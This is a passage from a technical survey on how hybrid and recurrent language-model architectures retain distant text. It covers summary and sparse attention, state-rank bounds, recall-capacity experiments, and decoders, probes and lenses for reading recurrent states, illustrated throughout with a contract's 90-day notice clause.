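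These are small models from a single author, but Yang also cites evidence from a released model. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V4.1-Flash, quality fell little when the software kept the cached global information, rebuilt the recent window states and only approximated the older relay. In a model like this, the global layers are probably the first place to look for the 90-day figure.

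Training also affects where a model stores distant text. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* combined window layers with recurrent layers and found that larger windows made long-context performance worse. With a short window, the model couldn't rely on local attention, so it learned to use its recurrent memory. Two models with the same kinds of layers may therefore store the same clause in different places.

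### Kwai Summary Attention

Global layers use a lot of memory because they keep an entry for every token. Some designs keep a compressed form of the distant text instead. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a design that splits the input into chunks of eight tokens and inserts a summary token after each chunk. All summary tokens start from the same learned vector. In each layer, a summary token attends only to the text in its own chunk. An ordinary token attends to the text so far in its own chunk, the text of the previous 128 chunks, and the summary tokens of all older chunks. Once a chunk falls outside this window of 128 chunks, the layer drops its text entries and keeps only the summary.

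For the contract, this gives 7,500 summary tokens. A summary layer stores about 8,500 entries instead of 60,000, and five or six summaries at known positions replace the 40 tokens of clause 14.3. These summaries resemble the soft tokens described earlier, except that the model produces them itself, with a new key and value in every layer.

The team trained a 1.9-billion-parameter model from scratch and also converted Qwen3-4B, an already trained transformer, by training it further. The main version has three summary layers for every full-attention layer. The scores below are for 128,000-token inputs on RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval, tracing, counting and question-answering tasks.

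| Model | Trained from scratch | Converted from Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 48.75 | 65.86 |
| Sliding windows and full attention | 56.64 | 66.27 |
| Summary layers only | 39.29 | 66.81 |
| Summary layers and full attention | 65.35 | 71.67 |

The mixed model also beat versions that used linear attention in place of the summary layers, by 5.48 points when trained from scratch and 3.69 after conversion. But the model trained from scratch with only summary layers scored lowest, so the summaries don't explain the result by themselves. The mixed model also doesn't always beat full attention. At 64,000 tokens, the converted version scored 76.04 and full attention scored 78.16.

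In an ablation, raising the chunk size from 8 to 64 lowered the average RULER score from 82.97 to 77.79. Memory use falls by less than a factor of eight because a quarter of the layers still cache every token. At 128,000 tokens, the mixed model's cache took up 6.47 GB, compared with 18.6 GB for full attention.

The OneRec Team calls this way of retaining distant text interpretable. It is, in the sense that each summary corresponds to a known chunk and an inspector can see which summaries a token attends to. But after the first layer, a summary can contain information from outside its chunk, even though the summary token attends only to tokens within it. In the first layer, the summary draws only on the chunk's eight tokens. In the second layer, those tokens have already absorbed information from the preceding thousand tokens, and the new summary draws on that mixture. From the third layer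 on, the mixture can also include content from the summaries of all older text.

Nothing in the training makes the summaries readable. During conversion, the team trained the model to match the original model's outputs and to predict the next token, but measured both only at the positions of ordinary text. The summary vectors were trained through their effect on predictions at later tokens, so they need not resemble any word.

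The report includes attention maps for a test in which the model had to find a sentence (the "needle") outside the window. In the mixed model, attention in the full-attention layers spiked sharply at the chunk containing the needle, and an early summary layer attended to the summary tokens at regular intervals. The model with only summary layers had a weak peak near the needle in its early layers and no comparable spike. The team suggests that this difference explains why the mixed model retrieves better. That is plausible, but the maps come from a single example, and the team didn't test whether removing the spike would make the model answer incorrectly. In the deeper layers, both models also put much of their attention on the earliest summaries, which act as attention sinks.

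The team names DeepSeek V4, another released model family, as following the same principle of compressing the cache along the length of the text.

### Native Sparse Attention

In *Native Sparse Attention*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek use compression mainly to decide which of the original tokens to read. Each layer has three branches with separate keys and values, and it adds up their outputs:

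$$o_t=\sum_{c} g_t^{c}\,\mathrm{Attn}(q_t,K_t^{c},V_t^{c}),\qquad c\in\{\text{compressed, selected, window}\}$$

Each gate $g_t^c$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. The compressed branch uses a small network to turn each run of 32 keys into one key, and each run of 32 values into one value. A new run starts every 16 tokens, so the runs overlap. The window branch covers the last 512 tokens.

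The selected branch depends on the compressed one. The layer compares the query with the compressed keys and uses the resulting weights to score blocks of 64 tokens. It adds the scores across the heads that share a cache and then attends to the original tokens in the top 16 blocks. These always include the first block and the two most recent ones, so the query determines only the other 13.

At the end of the contract, a query reads about 3,750 compressed entries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones, instead of all 60,000 tokens. The model still has to store all the original entries, because a later query may select any block. The method therefore saves reading time but not memory, whereas most compression in this report is meant to save memory.

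Yuan and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. It found a hidden sentence at every tested position in texts of 64,000 tokens. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, its average score was 0.469, against 0.437 for full attention and 0.423 for a method that computes full attention first and keeps only the highest-scoring tokens. Training with the sparse pattern from the start probably explains part of its higher score, since the third method applied its selection to a model trained without it.

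This design is easier to inspect than the summary layers of Kwai Summary Attention because the list of selected blocks is explicit and the original entries for clause 14.3 are still in the cache. If the model gives a wrong answer, an inspector can check whether any head group in any layer selected the block containing the clause. If none did, the error may have come from the compressed keys used to select blocks. If one did, the model had access to the original entries and the error came later. The test isn't conclusive, because the compressed branch also contributes its own values, so a correct answer could come from a compressed entry even when the model never selected the clause's block.

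### What an attention map shows

In an ordinary transformer, an attention map is a reasonable first clue to where an answer came from. When information is relayed between tokens, the final token's map shows the token that delivered the information rather than its source, and the delivering token may be a comma or a word in an unrelated clause. To find the source, an inspector has to check what that token attended to in the layer below, and repeat this down to the first layer.

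With five layers and a window of 128, information can travel 300 tokens by about 158 million routes, counting the positions it passes through but not the heads. Most of these routes will carry almost nothing, but an attention map shows only how much weight each token received, not which part of its vector the layer copied. A head may attend to a token for its own meaning or for information the token absorbed two layers earlier, and the weight is the same in both cases.

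Global layers carry information from distant text forward in fewer steps, but its exact source is still uncertain. In Muse Glimmer, the first global layer comes after three window layers, so the entry it stores at position 12,000 can depend on 6,141 earlier tokens. From the second global layer on, each entry can depend on every earlier token. Even strong attention to clause 14.3 therefore doesn't show that the model is retrieving the clause itself. The OneRec Team's spike at the needle is ambiguous for the same reason.

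A sensible first guess, based on results from Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), is that a relay token holds its own content and that of the token each head scores highest. In *InfoFlow*, they prove that a softmax head can efficiently retrieve only the token with the highest attention score. Isolating the second- or third-highest requires later layers with a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the length of the text. They also trained small two-layer transformers and tried to recover the top-scoring token from the vector that had attended to it. Training cut the error to as little as 8% of its value in an untrained network.

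The guess gets worse with every layer, because the top choice has absorbed other tokens of its own. Yu and colleagues estimate that packing a set of tokens into one vector and recovering them to within an error $\varepsilon$ takes a number of parameters that scales as

$$\varepsilon^{\,1-md/n}$$

for *m* tokens of *d* numbers each in a vector of *n* numbers. If the tokens have twice as many numbers as the vector, an error of 1% gives a factor of 100. If they have four times as many, it gives a million. The analysis treats tokens as continuous quantities, while real tokens come from a finite vocabulary, so the figures don't transfer directly. They do help to explain how a vector can determine the whole text before it, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, and still be impractical to decode.

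DeLise and Cromelin acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural. A correct answer shows that some usable trace of the code survived, but not which entries held it. A wrong answer doesn't show that the trace was gone. They propose changing the retained entries directly and tracing the computation step by step to find the path the information took. In a local-global model, changing the global layers' entries for clause 14.3 may not be enough, because the window layers may already have passed copies of the number 90 to later tokens.

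## Theorems and recall tests on how much a state can hold

An inspector would want to know whether a recurrent state had room for the 90 days in clause 14.3 before searching for the figure there. That depends on how accurately the model has to retrieve it. Linear algebra sets a low limit on the number of associations a state can return without error, but a trained layer can retrieve many more if small errors are acceptable.

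### The rank bound

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A single write, $k_tv_t^\top$, has rank one because each of its rows is a multiple of $v_t$. For keys and values with *d* entries, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, prove that the state after *t* tokens satisfies

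$$\operatorname{rank}(S_t)\le\min(t,d)$$

The state starts as a matrix of zeros, which has rank zero. A plain write adds one outer product, and the rank of a sum of two matrices is at most the sum of their ranks, so each write raises the rank by at most one. A decay gate multiplies the whole matrix by one number, which can't raise the rank. The delta rule subtracts the value the state already returns for $k_t$ before it writes, but the total change is still one outer product, $\beta_t k_t(v_t-S_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top$, so it also raises the rank by at most one. After *t* tokens the rank is therefore at most *t*, and it can't exceed *d* because the matrix has only *d* rows.

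Each key has 128 entries, so the state can reach full rank at token 128, long before clause 14.3. Once the earlier keys span all 128 dimensions, every new key overlaps at least one of them, so new writes generally interfere with old ones.

The limit can also be lower. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) shows that the state's rank can't exceed the number of linearly independent keys, or of linearly independent values, that the head has produced. If a head's keys all lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, its state has a rank of at most ten, however long the text is.

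The rank of a matrix limits how many independent values it can recall exactly. If a matrix returns *K* independent values for *K* independent keys, its outputs span *K* dimensions, so its rank is at least *K*. In *When the Gradient Sees Rank*, Larson (2026) tested whether this limit matters in trained networks by capping the rank of small matrix memories during training. When an 8 by 8 matrix stored four random key-value pairs, at most 0.04% of reads were close to the right value with the rank capped at three, compared with 97% with the rank capped at four.

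But a language model picks the highest-scoring token, so a read only has to favour the right token over the alternatives, not return the exact value. Larson notes that the rank requirement doesn't apply to this kind of decoding, and cites a construction by Nichani, Lee and Bietti in which a matrix of rank *m* stores about *m* × *d* associations. For a full-rank state of 128 by 128, that is about 16,000 associations instead of 128. Interference becomes unavoidable once the keys fill the space, but the 90-day figure can stay recoverable long afterwards.

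### Effective rank and rank utilisation

The ordinary rank of a trained model's state matrix isn't very informative, because rounding errors alone can give the matrix full rank. Researchers look at its singular values instead. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular query directions that produce perpendicular outputs. For queries of length one, the lengths of those outputs are the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_d$. The ordinary rank counts every singular value above zero, including ones too small to matter.

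An effective rank discounts the small ones, but definitions differ. Sun and colleagues count the singular values larger than a ten-thousandth of $\sigma_1$. Nazari and Rusch use

$$\operatorname{er}(S)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},\qquad u(S)=\frac{\operatorname{er}(S)}{d}$$

and call $u$ the rank utilisation. It equals one when the state responds equally strongly in every direction and is close to zero when one direction dominates.

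A state can count as high-rank in one paper and badly underused in the other because the two define effective rank differently. Suppose a 128 by 128 state has one singular value of 10 and 127 of 0.1. Sun and colleagues would give it an effective rank of 128, since all 128 values exceed the threshold of 0.001. The other formula gives an effective rank of 1.01 and a utilisation of 0.8%.

Low utilisation can make reads sensitive to small errors in the query. In the example, a query of length one along a weak direction returns an output of length 0.1. If the query has a 1% error along the strong direction, the error adds an output of length 0.1, as large as the correct one. Nazari and Rusch prove that, in the worst case, a state amplifies relative errors in the query by at least $1/\sqrt{u}$. This result applies to the worst combination of query and error, so it doesn't give the error of a typical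 read.

### Two kinds of head in Qwen3-Next

Sun and colleagues tracked effective rank in Qwen3-Next, a 48-layer hybrid model from Alibaba. The linear-attention heads fell into two groups of roughly equal size, scattered across the layers without an obvious pattern. Effective rank rose quickly towards the maximum of 128 in one group and stayed very low throughout the text in the other.

A head's group hardly depended on the input. The same heads had high ranks on encyclopedia text, computer code and mathematical papers. Within a layer, the ordering of heads at one point in a text closely matched the ordering much later (correlation above 0.90 in most layers). Text that looped through the same few characters was an exception, with ranks that oscillated and stayed low, as expected when repeated tokens supply few new keys.

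The paper also gives a proof that the pattern stays stable over time, but one step assumes that once a head's rank stops growing, it never grows again. A repeated token followed by a new one would break that assumption, so the evidence for stability comes from the measurements rather than the proof.

Sun and colleagues removed each group in turn to find out which one matters, testing the model on two sets of maths problems, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and on finding a sentence hidden in a long text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the model's two released versions.

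| Version and test | Intact | Without high-rank heads | Without low-rank heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, MATH-500 | 75.0 | 68.8 | 25.0 |
| Instruct, GSM8K | 100.0 | 96.9 | 75.0 |
| Instruct, hidden sentence | 93.8 | 90.6 | 46.9 |
| Thinking, MATH-500 | 78.1 | 65.6 | 25.0 |
| Thinking, GSM8K | 96.9 | 90.6 | 75.0 |
| Thinking, hidden sentence | 90.6 | 62.5 | 43.8 |

The low-rank heads clearly matter more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the high-rank heads are largely redundant, which seems too strong given that the Thinking version lost 28 points on retrieval without them. Every score is a multiple of 1/32, so each test may have had only 32 questions. If so, the Instruct version's small loss on retrieval is one question, and the Thinking version's is nine.

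Their explanation, which they didn't test directly, is that high-rank heads store everything indiscriminately until the contents interfere, while low-rank heads store a few items without interference. If it is right, the state would be easier to interpret, because the heads that matter most would also have the fewest directions to decode.

Larson's small networks show that a model can have a full-rank state without using all of that rank. In one task, a 16 by 16 matrix stepped through a cycle of eight items, which requires a rank of eight. The trained matrices had an effective rank of 16.0 (by a third definition, based on entropy), but half of that rank lay in directions that the task's queries barely reached. In another test, with 32 by 32 matrices, the effective rank reached 91 to 97% of its target, but only 41 to 65% of reads came close to the right value. These networks have fewer than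 a million parameters, so they show only that a state can have high rank without allowing accurate recall.

### Removing half of the state

If trained states are underused, it should be possible to shrink them. Nazari and Rusch did this by deleting some of the entries of each head's keys and queries, which removes the matching rows of the state, and then briefly retraining the model. When they removed half of the state from a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on a set of short tasks fell from 59.4% to about 58% with the best methods for choosing entries. It fell to 57.8% when the entries were chosen at random, so the choice hardly mattered on these tasks.

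Recall suffered much more. In texts of 4,000 tokens, the halved model found a hidden sentence 61.9% of the time, compared with 81.3% before, and its score on the broader RULER tests fell from 38.8 to 27.5. Capacity that seems unnecessary for predicting ordinary text can still be needed to recall a particular detail.

When Nazari and Rusch halved the states in the linear layers of Qwen3.5, a hybrid model with 9 billion parameters, it still found every hidden sentence, and its RULER score fell only from 93.9 to 93.6. They suggest that its softmax layers preserve a direct path to distant tokens. So if a hybrid model correctly answers a question about the supply contract's notice period, that is weak evidence that its recurrent states hold the 90 days.

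### Counting recalled pairs

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured capacity more directly with a synthetic task. Each input begins with random pairs of tokens, a key followed by its value. Filler tokens follow, with some of the keys repeated among them. The model has to give the value paired with each repeated key. The pairs are new in each input, so the model can't memorise them during training.

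A single layer whose heads had states totalling 1,024 numbers learned to recall about 32 pairs, and layers with 256 and 4,096 numbers followed the same ratio. Increasing the parameter count from 0.27 million to 4.4 million while keeping the state the same size made little difference, and neither did most ways of dividing the state among heads. Plain linear attention with a total of *S* numbers in its state recalled about *S*/32 pairs with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and about *S*/36 with a vocabulary of 32,768.

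The lower ratio for the larger vocabulary makes sense because each value takes more information to specify. In the smaller vocabulary, half of the tokens are values, so each value is one of 4,096 and takes 12 bits. At 32 numbers per pair, that is 0.38 bits per number. If the larger vocabulary is divided the same way, a value takes 14 bits and the result is 0.39 bits per number. The state seems to hold a roughly constant amount of retrievable information per number, far below the 16 bits that a number typically occupies in memory.

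There was no sharp cutoff. Accuracy declined gradually as the number of pairs grew, which is what one would expect from overlapping writes.

The language models that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained have eight heads per layer, each with a 128 by 128 state, so each layer's state holds 131,072 numbers. Dividing by 36 gives a predicted capacity of about 3,600 associations per layer. To check this, they trained single layers of that size on the recall task. Given 4,096 pairs in a text of about 16,000 tokens, a DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442 and a plain linear-attention layer recalled 3,018. The DeltaNet result is close to the prediction and about 27 times the 128 dimensions of a head's keys.

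By this measure, one layer has ample room for a notice period. But the layer in the test was trained only on this task, with the number of pairs rising gradually, and every question repeated a key exactly. The short convolution also lets a single layer link each key to the value beside it. A layer in a language model must also support general prediction, and a user asking about a price rise may not repeat the clause's wording.

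### What ordinary training leaves unused

To test whether this capacity appears in language models, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the same passage twice and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token in the second copy. With 2,048-token passages, softmax attention scored 95.4% and DeltaNet 56%. DeltaNet could score about 50% without seeing the first copy, by guessing from the wording of the second. With 4,096-token passages, the first copy hardly improved DeltaNet's predictions.

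After further training on copying alone, the same model scored 99.8% at 4,096 tokens with states of the same size, although its accuracy on ordinary text with no earlier copy to draw on fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. The original model's states were therefore large enough, but it hadn't learned to use their capacity. When a pretrained model can't recall the 90 days, its state isn't necessarily too small.

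One likely reason is that this kind of recall rarely helps a model predict web text. In a sample, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair that had already appeared in the same context. During the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto encouraged recall by inserting repeated sentences and giving extra weight to predictions that benefited from distant text. In a model with Kimi Delta Attention, accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose from 21.0% to 39.1%. Using both changes throughout training raised it to 48.9%, close to the 52.1% of softmax attention with standard training. The state stayed the same size, but the models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

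Recall scores also depend on how the prompt cues the answer. In one experiment, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in a document with random words, so that a correct response had to come from the document. With the original trivia question, softmax attention gave the replacement 16.4% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4%. When the prompt instead repeated the four words just before the answer, the scores were 73.8% and 60.3%. The synthetic tests use exact cues like these, so what they measure is closer to looking up a phrase than to answering a question about a document.

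### The limit on copying

Copying is an older test of the same limit. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found in *Repeat After Me* (2024) that transformers copy text better than state-space models. A counting argument shows that any fixed-size memory must fail at copying once the text is long enough.

Suppose the state occupies *b* bits, so it can take at most $2^b$ different values. After reading a text, the model has to reproduce it from the state alone. If it always picks the highest-scoring token, each state leads to one output, so the model can reproduce at most $2^b$ different texts. There are $V^n$ possible texts of *n* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*. The chance of copying a random one correctly is therefore at most

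$$\frac{2^b}{V^n}$$

and copying every such text requires at least $n\log_2V$ bits. A KV cache avoids the problem because *b* grows with *n*.

For the layer with 131,072 numbers, at 16 bits each, *b* is about 2.1 million. A random token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits, so the bound allows about 140,000 tokens. Trained layers copy far fewer. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's version of the test, the layer stopped updating its state during the copy and received the correct previous token at each step. Out of 4,096 random tokens, plain linear attention predicted 3,743 correctly, DeltaNet 3,701 and Gated DeltaNet 3,605. The counting bound is about 37 times the best of these results. It proves that the layer cannot perfectly copy arbitrarily long random texts, but it is too loose to show whether a particular state could have kept clause 14.3.

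Kimi Delta Attention copied only 1,988 tokens with a state of the same size. This design gives each key entry its own decay rate, and 44% of the entries lost more than half their contents within one token. Yet among the four linear designs that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained as language models, it did best overall on recall benchmarks. Copying capacity is evidently a poor guide to how much a model remembers from real documents.

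States that hold similar amounts can hold different parts of a text. In smaller copying tests, six designs were within about 6% of plain linear attention in total recall. The three that use the delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, while plain linear attention copied the first 16 slightly more accurately. This difference may matter more than total recall for a clause a fifth of the way into a document.

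### Why longer texts need larger states

Real text is more predictable than random tokens, so a model needs to keep less of it. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, ask how the necessary amount grows with length. They split a text of *L* tokens into a first half *X* and a second half *Y*, and consider the mutual information between them:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify the second half, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average number still needed by someone who knows the first. The difference is the amount of information, in bits, that the first half gives about the second.

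Chen and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the two halves of a text from the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the second half with and without the first, and checked the result with another estimator. In old books and Wikipedia articles, the mutual information grew as a power of the text's length, $L^\beta$ with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, across thousands of tokens. Earlier estimates of the exponent ranged from about 0.5 to 0.95. With an exponent of 0.8, a text ten times as long would have about 6.3 times as much mutual information between its halves.

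Links between individual words weaken with distance, but many weak links can add up to a lot of shared information between the two halves of a text. Chen and colleagues constructed two families of artificial sequences to show that the rate of weakening doesn't determine how much information the halves share. The links between single positions weaken in the same way in both families, but the shared information grows as a power of length in one and only logarithmically in the other.

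A recurrent model can use the first half of a text to predict the second half only through its state, so it can't use more shared information than the state can hold. Chen and colleagues conclude that for a model to keep handling longer texts well, its state must grow at least as fast as the mutual information. A KV cache meets this condition because it grows in proportion to length and $\beta$ is at most one. A fixed-size state must eventually be too small, however well the model uses it.

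The condition concerns rates of growth, so it doesn't give the text length at which a particular state becomes too small, and a designer can increase that length by making the state larger. The condition also averages over all the information in the first half of a text that helps to predict the second. The 90-day notice period in clause 14.3 helps to predict only the few later tokens that depend on it. A model could lose the notice period and still keep enough information about the contract's vocabulary, parties and subject to predict most of what follows.

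## Decoders, probes and lenses that read text out of the state

A recurrent state may have room for the 90 days in clause 14.3, but a person can't read the figure directly from the state. Researchers have tried to turn states back into words with decoders, probes and lenses. A decoder is a second network trained to rebuild the text, a probe is trained to predict a single property of the text, and a lens turns the state into scores over the vocabulary. All three have produced readable results, mostly on texts of a few hundred tokens or fewer.

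### Rebuilding the text from the final state

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, freeze pretrained Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters to measure what ordinary training taught them to keep. The frozen model reads a text and passes its final state to a decoder. The decoder is a second copy of the same model that starts from this state instead of from zeros and writes the text out one token at a time. They train only the decoder, using 282 million tokens from the Pile, the dataset Mamba was trained on.

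They trained a separate decoder for each text length from 4 to 256 tokens and scored the results with ROUGE F1, which combines the share of reconstructed tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered, on a scale from 0 to 100. With the 130-million-parameter model, the score was 98.6 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. Larger models generally did better on the longer texts, although the 790-million model beat the 1.4-billion model at 64 and 256 tokens.

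The state was large enough to hold the text. The smallest model has 24 layers, each with a 1,536 by 16 state, or about 590,000 numbers in total. A text of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 4,000 bits to specify. Lindqvist and Orvieto's results imply that layers trained on recall store 0.38 bits per number, and at that rate a state of this size could hold more than 200,000 bits. Hossain and colleagues likewise present their results as a finding about what pretrained models keep rather than about the limits of the architecture.

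The losses also depended on the kind of word. On English news text split into 256-token pieces, the omission rate (the share of a token's occurrences that were missing from the reconstruction) was highest for numbers, at 50.8% for the smallest model and 22.7% for the largest. Among names, it was highest for organisations, at 35.8% and 12.3%. When a number appeared in the wrong form, the error averaged 8.4 times the true value in the smallest model and twice the true value in the largest.

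A reconstruction of clause 14.3 would therefore probably keep "written notice" but might well lose the number 90. Mathematical text fared worst overall, scoring 41.6 at 256 tokens compared with 69.7 for ordinary web pages. Tweets in African American Vernacular English scored 59.7, and equivalent tweets in Standard American English scored 65.3. Hossain and colleagues suggest that rarity is part of the reason. In a sample of the training data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner (a word such as "the") appeared about 16,000 times.

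### What the decoder contributes

The decoder is itself a language model, so it can fill gaps with likely words. If the state indicates a contract, a supplier and a price rise, the decoder may write "written notice" because such contracts usually contain that phrase. A score of 66.6 on natural text therefore reflects both how much the state retains and how predictable the text is.

An experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests how large the second part could be. They replaced the text with random sequences of numeric tokens, which knowledge of language doesn't help to predict. At 256 tokens, the smallest model's score fell from 66.5 to 0.5. Neither Mamba nor the decoder had trained on sequences like these, so the low score doesn't establish that the state holds almost nothing. Still, the drop makes the natural-text score look less like a measurement of the state.

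They also found that omissions rise with perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to Mamba, and concluded that the state stores surprising text less accurately. The same pattern would appear if the state stored all text equally badly and the decoder filled in the predictable parts. Starting the decoder from the state of an unrelated text of the same kind would help separate the two explanations, because anything it got right would be guesswork.

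A decoder can also lose information that the state contains. In another test, each text consisted of one token repeated up to 256 times. The reconstruction contained the right token in more than 90% of cases, but the decoder reliably stopped at the right number of repetitions only for texts of four tokens. For every greater length, it most often continued to the limit of 300. This failure probably comes from the decoder, because each decoder had trained on texts of a single length and could have learned where to stop even without a count in the state.

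Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that decoder errors may account for some omissions. They argue that the effect can't be large because their method reproduces earlier findings about text length, model size and token position. That agreement supports the general trends, but it provides little evidence about whether the true omission rate for numbers is 50.8% or half that.

### Where in the text the losses fall

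Hossain and colleagues report that tokens at the beginning of a text went missing up to six times as often as tokens at the end, but according to the caption of the figure they cite for this, later positions have more errors. Both may be true if the first claim counts missing tokens and the second counts tokens in the wrong position. The decoder writes from the first word onwards, so one word dropped early can shift every later word. The decoder also received a small buffer with the last four inputs to each layer's short convolution, which makes the very last tokens easy to recover whatever the recurrent state contains.

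Models' answers also provide evidence of such a recency bias. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) hid a statement in a long document and asked models about it. The statement contained a deliberate factual error, so models couldn't answer from what they had learned in training. Mamba-Codestral-7B, a state-space model that accepts up to 256,000 tokens, did better when the statement was near the end of the document than when it was near the beginning. The transformer Mistral-7B did about equally well wherever the statement was.

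A Mamba model can also recall the start of its input well, not just the most recent part. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of up to 128 short statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked for the object of one of them. Accuracy was high for the first and last items and dipped in the middle. They traced the advantage of the first item to a small set of channels whose contents decay slowly. Clearing the recurrence in those channels while the model read the first statement sharply reduced recall of that statement, while clearing the same number of random channels had little effect.

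The gates of Mamba-2 also show slow decay. In one layer examined in *Stuffed Mamba* (2024), three of eight heads retained more than 99% of the first token's write after 8,000 tokens. This figure doesn't show whether that write could still be separated from the 8,000 others added on top of it.

Facts in the middle of the context seem to be the hardest to recover. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) trained probes on the vector of the last prompt token, after the model had read a list of key-value pairs and a question about one of them. When the pair was in the middle of the list, the probes recovered the answer 40.7% of the time in state-space models, compared with 88.2% in transformers and 98.2% in hybrids. For the last pair, average probe accuracy was above 90% in all three kinds of model. These probes measure what reached the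 residual stream after the question, so a low score could mean that the state had lost the pair or that the query failed to retrieve it.

Clause 14.3 is a fifth of the way into the contract, so it doesn't benefit from being first or recent. The contract is 234 times as long as the longest text that Hossain and colleagues tried to reconstruct. The evidence from longer texts comes from models' answers and gates, which don't reveal the words a state contains.

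### The raw state and the layer's output

A probe predicts only a label, such as "positive" or "negative", which is much less than a reconstruction of the text. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, used probes to compare two places where Mamba-130M might store a summary of a sentence, the raw final state and the layer's output. The model computes this output by reading the state with a query and passing the result through a gate and a learned projection. They froze the model and trained a small classifier on each kind of vector.

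The table gives results on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether two sentences are paraphrases. The grammar score is a correlation, and a probe that always gives the same answer scores zero.

| Vector given to the probe | Sentiment | Grammar | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state, averaged | 79.0% | 0.000 | 69.9% |
| Output after every 32 tokens | 80.5% | 0.246 | 73.0% |
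| Average of all outputs | 84.4% | 0.253 | 71.4% |

The outputs clearly held more usable information about grammar. With the raw state, the probe labelled all 1,043 test sentences grammatical, including the 322 that weren't, and the same happened with three different random seeds. Wagh and Singh attribute this to the state vectors pointing in almost exactly the same direction. For ten unrelated sentences, on subjects from cats to quantum mechanics, the average cosine similarity was 0.9999 (1 means identical directions). They argue that a probe with nearly constant input can learn only the most common answer.

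The paper's results make that explanation doubtful. The same kind of state vector gave 79.0% on sentiment, where a constant answer would score about 50%, so the small differences between the vectors carry information. On another set of sentences, the outputs taken after every 32 tokens also had an average similarity of 0.9999, slightly higher than the raw states' 0.9992, yet the grammar probe worked on those outputs. A large component shared by all sentences can make small differences hard for a probe to detect without removing them. Subtracting the average vector before training the probe would be a simple check.

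The "raw" state in this comparison also leaves out information, because Wagh and Singh averaged the 16 state numbers in each channel of Mamba-130M into one. This is equivalent to reading every state with the same query, which weights all 16 entries equally. The model computes a new query at each token, so a fixed query may miss most of what the model retrieves. The experiment shows that this average is a poor summary of a sentence's grammar in one small model, but it doesn't establish whether the full state is also a poor summary.

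*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) trained small Mamba models to recall key-value pairs and then examined their states. The raw states showed no clear pattern, but projecting them onto the vocabulary produced a table of keys against values that closely matched the pairs in the input. The task was synthetic and gave the models nothing else to store, so the state of a model that has read a contract would look much less tidy.

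A probe can miss content that the model retrieves easily. *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) trained models with two matrix states to recall the value paired with a key. Erasing the first state before the question reduced accuracy to 3.4% or less, about chance, while erasing the second left it above 99%. The models were therefore getting their answers from the first state. Yet linear probes trained on 24,576 examples of the states and queries couldn't accurately reproduce the value vectors. According to the paper, this failure doesn't rule out a working linear readout or show that the storage is nonlinear.

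### A lens made from averaged derivatives

A lens reads text out of the state without a decoder trained on the text to be recovered. The oldest, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the map that the model uses after its last layer to score the vocabulary. The scores are misleading if the two layers use different coordinates, so a tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, which computes the correction from the model's derivatives. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes what this lens is meant to recover as "verbalizable" information, which the model doesn't output but could if asked. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the lens comes from the model's derivatives and isn't fitted to a decoding objective. It is therefore less able than a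 trained decoder to fill gaps with plausible text.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, built such lenses for the recurrent states of Mamba models. The idea is to ask what would happen at the top of the model if one number in a layer's state were slightly larger. Let $s_t$ be the layer's state after token *t*, written as one long vector, and let *Z* be the sum of the residual stream vectors after the last layer, over the positions of a prompt. The derivative $\partial Z/\partial s_t$ is a table that gives the change in each entry of *Z* per unit of change in each entry of the state. The lens is its average:

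$$J=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\!\left[\frac{\partial Z(x)}{\partial s_t}\right]$$

The average runs over the positions *t* in each prompt *x*, and then over 1,000 prompts of at most 128 tokens each from Wikipedia. (The sums leave out the first 16 positions and the last one.)

A change in the state can reach the top of the model in two ways. The layer reads the state at token *t*, and part of the state also survives into token *t* + 1, where the layer reads it again. Let $r_t$ be the effect through the read at token *t*, and $A_{t+1}$ the factor that carries the state forward to the next token. The total effect $g_t$ follows by working backwards from the last token, *T*:

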